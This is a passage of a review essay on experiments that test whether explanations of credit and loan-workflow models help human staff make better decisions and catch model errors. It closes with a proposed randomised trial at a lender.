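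With eight participants, the study can show which mistakes people make but not how common they are. Its findings are also relevant to the process graphs that Käppel and colleagues drew from attention weights for the Dutch loan log. Analysts are used to reading such graphs, but the published scores measure how well the graphs agree with the model, not whether readers draw the right conclusions from them.

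### Deciding on applications from the Dutch log

Only one of these user studies involves loan cases from the Dutch lender. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, trained a random forest on the 2017 log to predict whether a case would end in acceptance, cancellation or rejection once the customer returned the signed offer. The forest was right 85% of the time. The researchers added applicant details such as income and age, generating half at random and half by rules so that some would be useful to the model.

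The 179 participants were master's students (mostly in business and IT), PhD researchers in process mining, and people recruited online through Prolific. More than half had never worked with process mining. Each saw four applications, two that the model had predicted correctly and two incorrectly, and decided whether to accept or reject each one. They then saw an explanation and decided again. Some got a list of important inputs from LIME, some an if-then rule, and some a counterfactual. Half were told that the model was 96% accurate and half that it was 63% accurate, although the model was the same.

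| Accuracy shown | Explanation | Right decisions out of 4, before / after | Agreement with the model out of 4, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Important inputs | 2.14 / 2.21 | 3.17 / 2.90 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27 / 2.23 | 3.13 / 3.30 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 / 1.85 | 3.59 / 3.41 |
| 63% | Important inputs | 2.13 / 2.45 | 3.42 / 3.16 |
| 63% | Rule | 2.39 / 2.52 | 3.29 / 3.23 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 / 2.84 | 3.16 / 3.48 |

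Someone who always agreed with the model would score exactly 2, and someone who tossed a coin would score 2 on average. Most groups did little better. Participants accepted more than three of the four predictions on average, even though two were wrong, which Chae and colleagues interpret as over-reliance.

They report that counterfactuals significantly improved decisions, by 0.31 on average, and that most of the gain came from the group shown the 63% figure. That group's numbers are inconsistent. Its members agreed with 3.48 predictions on average after the explanation. Since only two predictions were right, they must have accepted at least 1.48 wrong ones, which leaves at most 2.52 right decisions, but the reported figure is 2.84. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the researchers scored the answers differently from their description. Without that group, the evidence for counterfactuals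 is a gain of 0.15 that could easily be due to chance. Every group also saw an explanation before deciding again, so some of the gains may come simply from reconsidering.

The researchers also conclude that people decide better when they believe the model is less accurate. Before any explanation, the groups shown an accuracy of 63% scored about 0.26 higher than those shown 96%. Almost all of this gap came from one 96% group, which scored 1.70. Without it, the averages were about 2.21 for the 96% groups and 2.26 for the 63% groups. If the 96% label had made people trust the model too readily, they should have agreed with it more often, but agreement before the explanations was 3.29 under both labels.

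The best-supported finding is that people's opinion of an explanation poorly predicts its effect. Participants rated the rules highest for satisfaction and simplicity, but the rules hardly changed their decisions. None of the three explanation styles significantly changed how confident they felt.

Even an unambiguous result would apply only partly to a bank. The participants used a workflow model to decide whether to lend, as if it were a credit model. The study counted a decision as correct if it matched the outcome in the Dutch lender's log, which shows how each case ended but not whether the borrower repaid.

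### Experiments with loan evaluators

The most encouraging evidence comes from a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025). The researchers varied how much information the company's human evaluators had about an applicant and whether they saw an explanation of the credit model's output. Evaluators given only the extra information or only the explanation did not improve on the model's decisions. Those given both significantly lowered the default rate compared with the model alone, and the gap between men and women shrank.

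Lu and Zhang attribute this to rethinking. An explanation draws the evaluator's attention to certain facts, and the evaluator then connects them with other facts in the file that the model overlooked. This requires a file that contains other facts, so a bank that gives its reviewers little more than a list of four reasons should expect them to approve what the model decided.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a related field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together, with limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, by an amount that varied across the four conditions. Disagreement helped only up to a point, and was most useful when evaluators noticed that the algorithm contradicted itself. A hypothetical example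 is an algorithm that recommends refusal although nearly all the factors it highlights favour the applicant.

Lu reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators overruled the algorithm, but led them to choose better cases to overrule. The algorithm was already accurate, so the gains came from a small number of corrections, and evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse. The corrections were mostly approvals of good applicants whom the algorithm would have turned down, and they did not significantly increase the number of risky approvals.

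These two experiments measured what the human-review duties require, and they did so with real loan evaluators. However, Lu and Zhang worked on both, so the findings still need confirmation from another team and another kind of lender. The evaluators also received a recommendation to approve or refuse, which they could contradict. A workflow model that gives Jansen a 0.80 chance of cancellation makes no recommendation, so a handler has no obvious way to notice a contradiction.

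### What staff know that the model does not

Staff can correct a model only if they see something it missed, and two studies of lenders show when that happens. Neither tested explanations.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment run with a company that supplies credit scores to firms that sell to other businesses on credit. A random half of 428 such lenders received a slider for adjusting the credit line that the scoring model recommended. Lenders with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. The improvement in credit risk was limited to borrowers with little public information, namely private firms with no published accounts and no social media presence. When lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but also gained more sales.

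*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender to small businesses where loan officers make the final decision. The lender's system analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. An officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour. The system had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

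On average, the officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, though in 52% of cases they raised it. Officers did better when their notes recorded information the system could not easily capture, such as why a borrower was in a lawsuit or whether the family would help. They did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and also late on Fridays, during the busiest hours and just before dinner. Complexity and tiredness explained more of the variation than personal connections and sales targets did. The figures cover only approved loans, so they leave out any money officers saved by refusing applicants the system rated favourably.

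An officer who knows the reason for a lawsuit has to guess whether the model has already counted the lawsuit against the borrower. A faithful explanation would answer that question, which is probably its best use in loan work. It would also give the officer more to read late in the day.

### Biased models, and staff with reasons not to look

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on human oversight with bank employees. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran it with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources. The bankers' loan applicants were 528 members of the public who had played a game earlier. In the game, each player received 100 units of money, which tripled, and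 then chose how much to pay back. The bankers saw 12 pairs of these players, chose one from each pair to lend to, and earned more if their borrower had paid back more.

Some participants decided alone, and others had advice from one of two random forests. The "generic" model's inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" model left out. Both came with an explanation derived from LIME that gave each characteristic a plus or minus grade. The researchers told participants which model they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

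Participants followed the generic and fair models equally often. Without advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, their choices turned against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. A warning and a visible grade for gender did not lead participants to overrule the generic model more often than the fair one.

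Participants did not follow either model closely. In both professions, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in grades was large. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The experiment therefore found too little reliance, whereas Chae and colleagues found too much, and in both cases people were bad at telling good advice from bad. Because every group with advice also had the grades, the experiment cannot show what the explanations contributed.

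In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them that guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

Money may explain part of the result. The generic model was more accurate in the lending task (92% against 85%), so participants whose pay depended on repayment had a reason to accept it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this motive in a laboratory experiment (AEA RCT Registry, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*). Participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When an explanation revealed that the model penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were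 more likely to override it, even though its recommendation was the profitable one. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

Chan's participants also undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate by adding to what they already knew. If bank staff behave the same way, they won't read explanations placed behind an optional button in the cases where oversight matters most. The bank would do better to show explanations by default and to reward staff for catching errors as well as for loans repaid.

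### Confidence without accuracy

Supporters of explanations usually start from what staff would want to know. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, describes a loan officer who wants to understand a recommendation by looking at similar past applicants, and offers a method for finding them. This is plausible and matches what some of the experts in Rizzi and colleagues' study requested, but wanting the information does not show that it leads to better decisions.

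The main worry is that explanations persuade people for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where counsellors used a model to help assess newly registered job seekers, and some of them also saw SHAP values. It argues that people gain unwarranted confidence in an option when the explanation fits what they already believe. Jansen's handler may well believe that customers who ignore three calls are lost. An explanation that attributes the prediction to the calls will then seem to confirm that belief, and the handler may stop calling.

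A stock-trading study that Chae and colleagues cite found a similar pattern. Lists of important inputs and if-then rules improved decisions only when the AI was highly accurate, as would be expected if the explanations mostly made people follow its advice. That effect might satisfy a bank with a good model, but it is useless for oversight, which is meant to catch the model's mistakes.

The best counter-evidence comes from the experiments at lenders, where explanations helped people choose better which decisions to overrule. These results are compatible with the student results, because evaluators with a detailed file can check an explanation against it, while students given four short descriptions and someone else's list of reasons have little to check it with. LIME and SHAP also often disagree, so a handler who sees only one list cannot know that the other would have given different reasons.

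### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed bank staff explanations of a transformer's predictions about loan cases in a real loan process. Chen's study comes closest because the lender's system uses large language models for part of the analysis, but the study did not test explanations. Chae's experiment used a real loan log, but the model was a random forest and the participants were students. The Joint Research Centre's study involved real bankers, but the loans were part of a game.

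A lender with a workflow model could run the experiment itself by dividing its handlers at random into three groups. One group would see no predictions, one would see the predicted chance of cancellation, and one would see both the prediction and an explanation. The lender would then compare the share of customers who sign in each group. The cancellation rate in the 2017 log was 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, each group would need about 3,760 cases, or roughly 11,300 in all. The Dutch lender received about 2,600 applications a month, so this would take between four and five months. It would take longer in practice because one handler's cases tend to resemble one another.

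To test whether handlers can recognise a wrong prediction, the bank could give them closed files whose outcomes they do not know, including some the model got wrong, and count how many right and wrong predictions they reject with and without the explanation. The share of signed offers would not show this. Because the files are closed, a handler's phone call cannot change the outcome. The bank should choose files in which the model's mistake is visible to someone who knows the process, such as a cancellation predicted for a customer who had already asked for a new offer. If handlers miss those mistakes, the explanation is not helping them oversee the model, however clear they find it.
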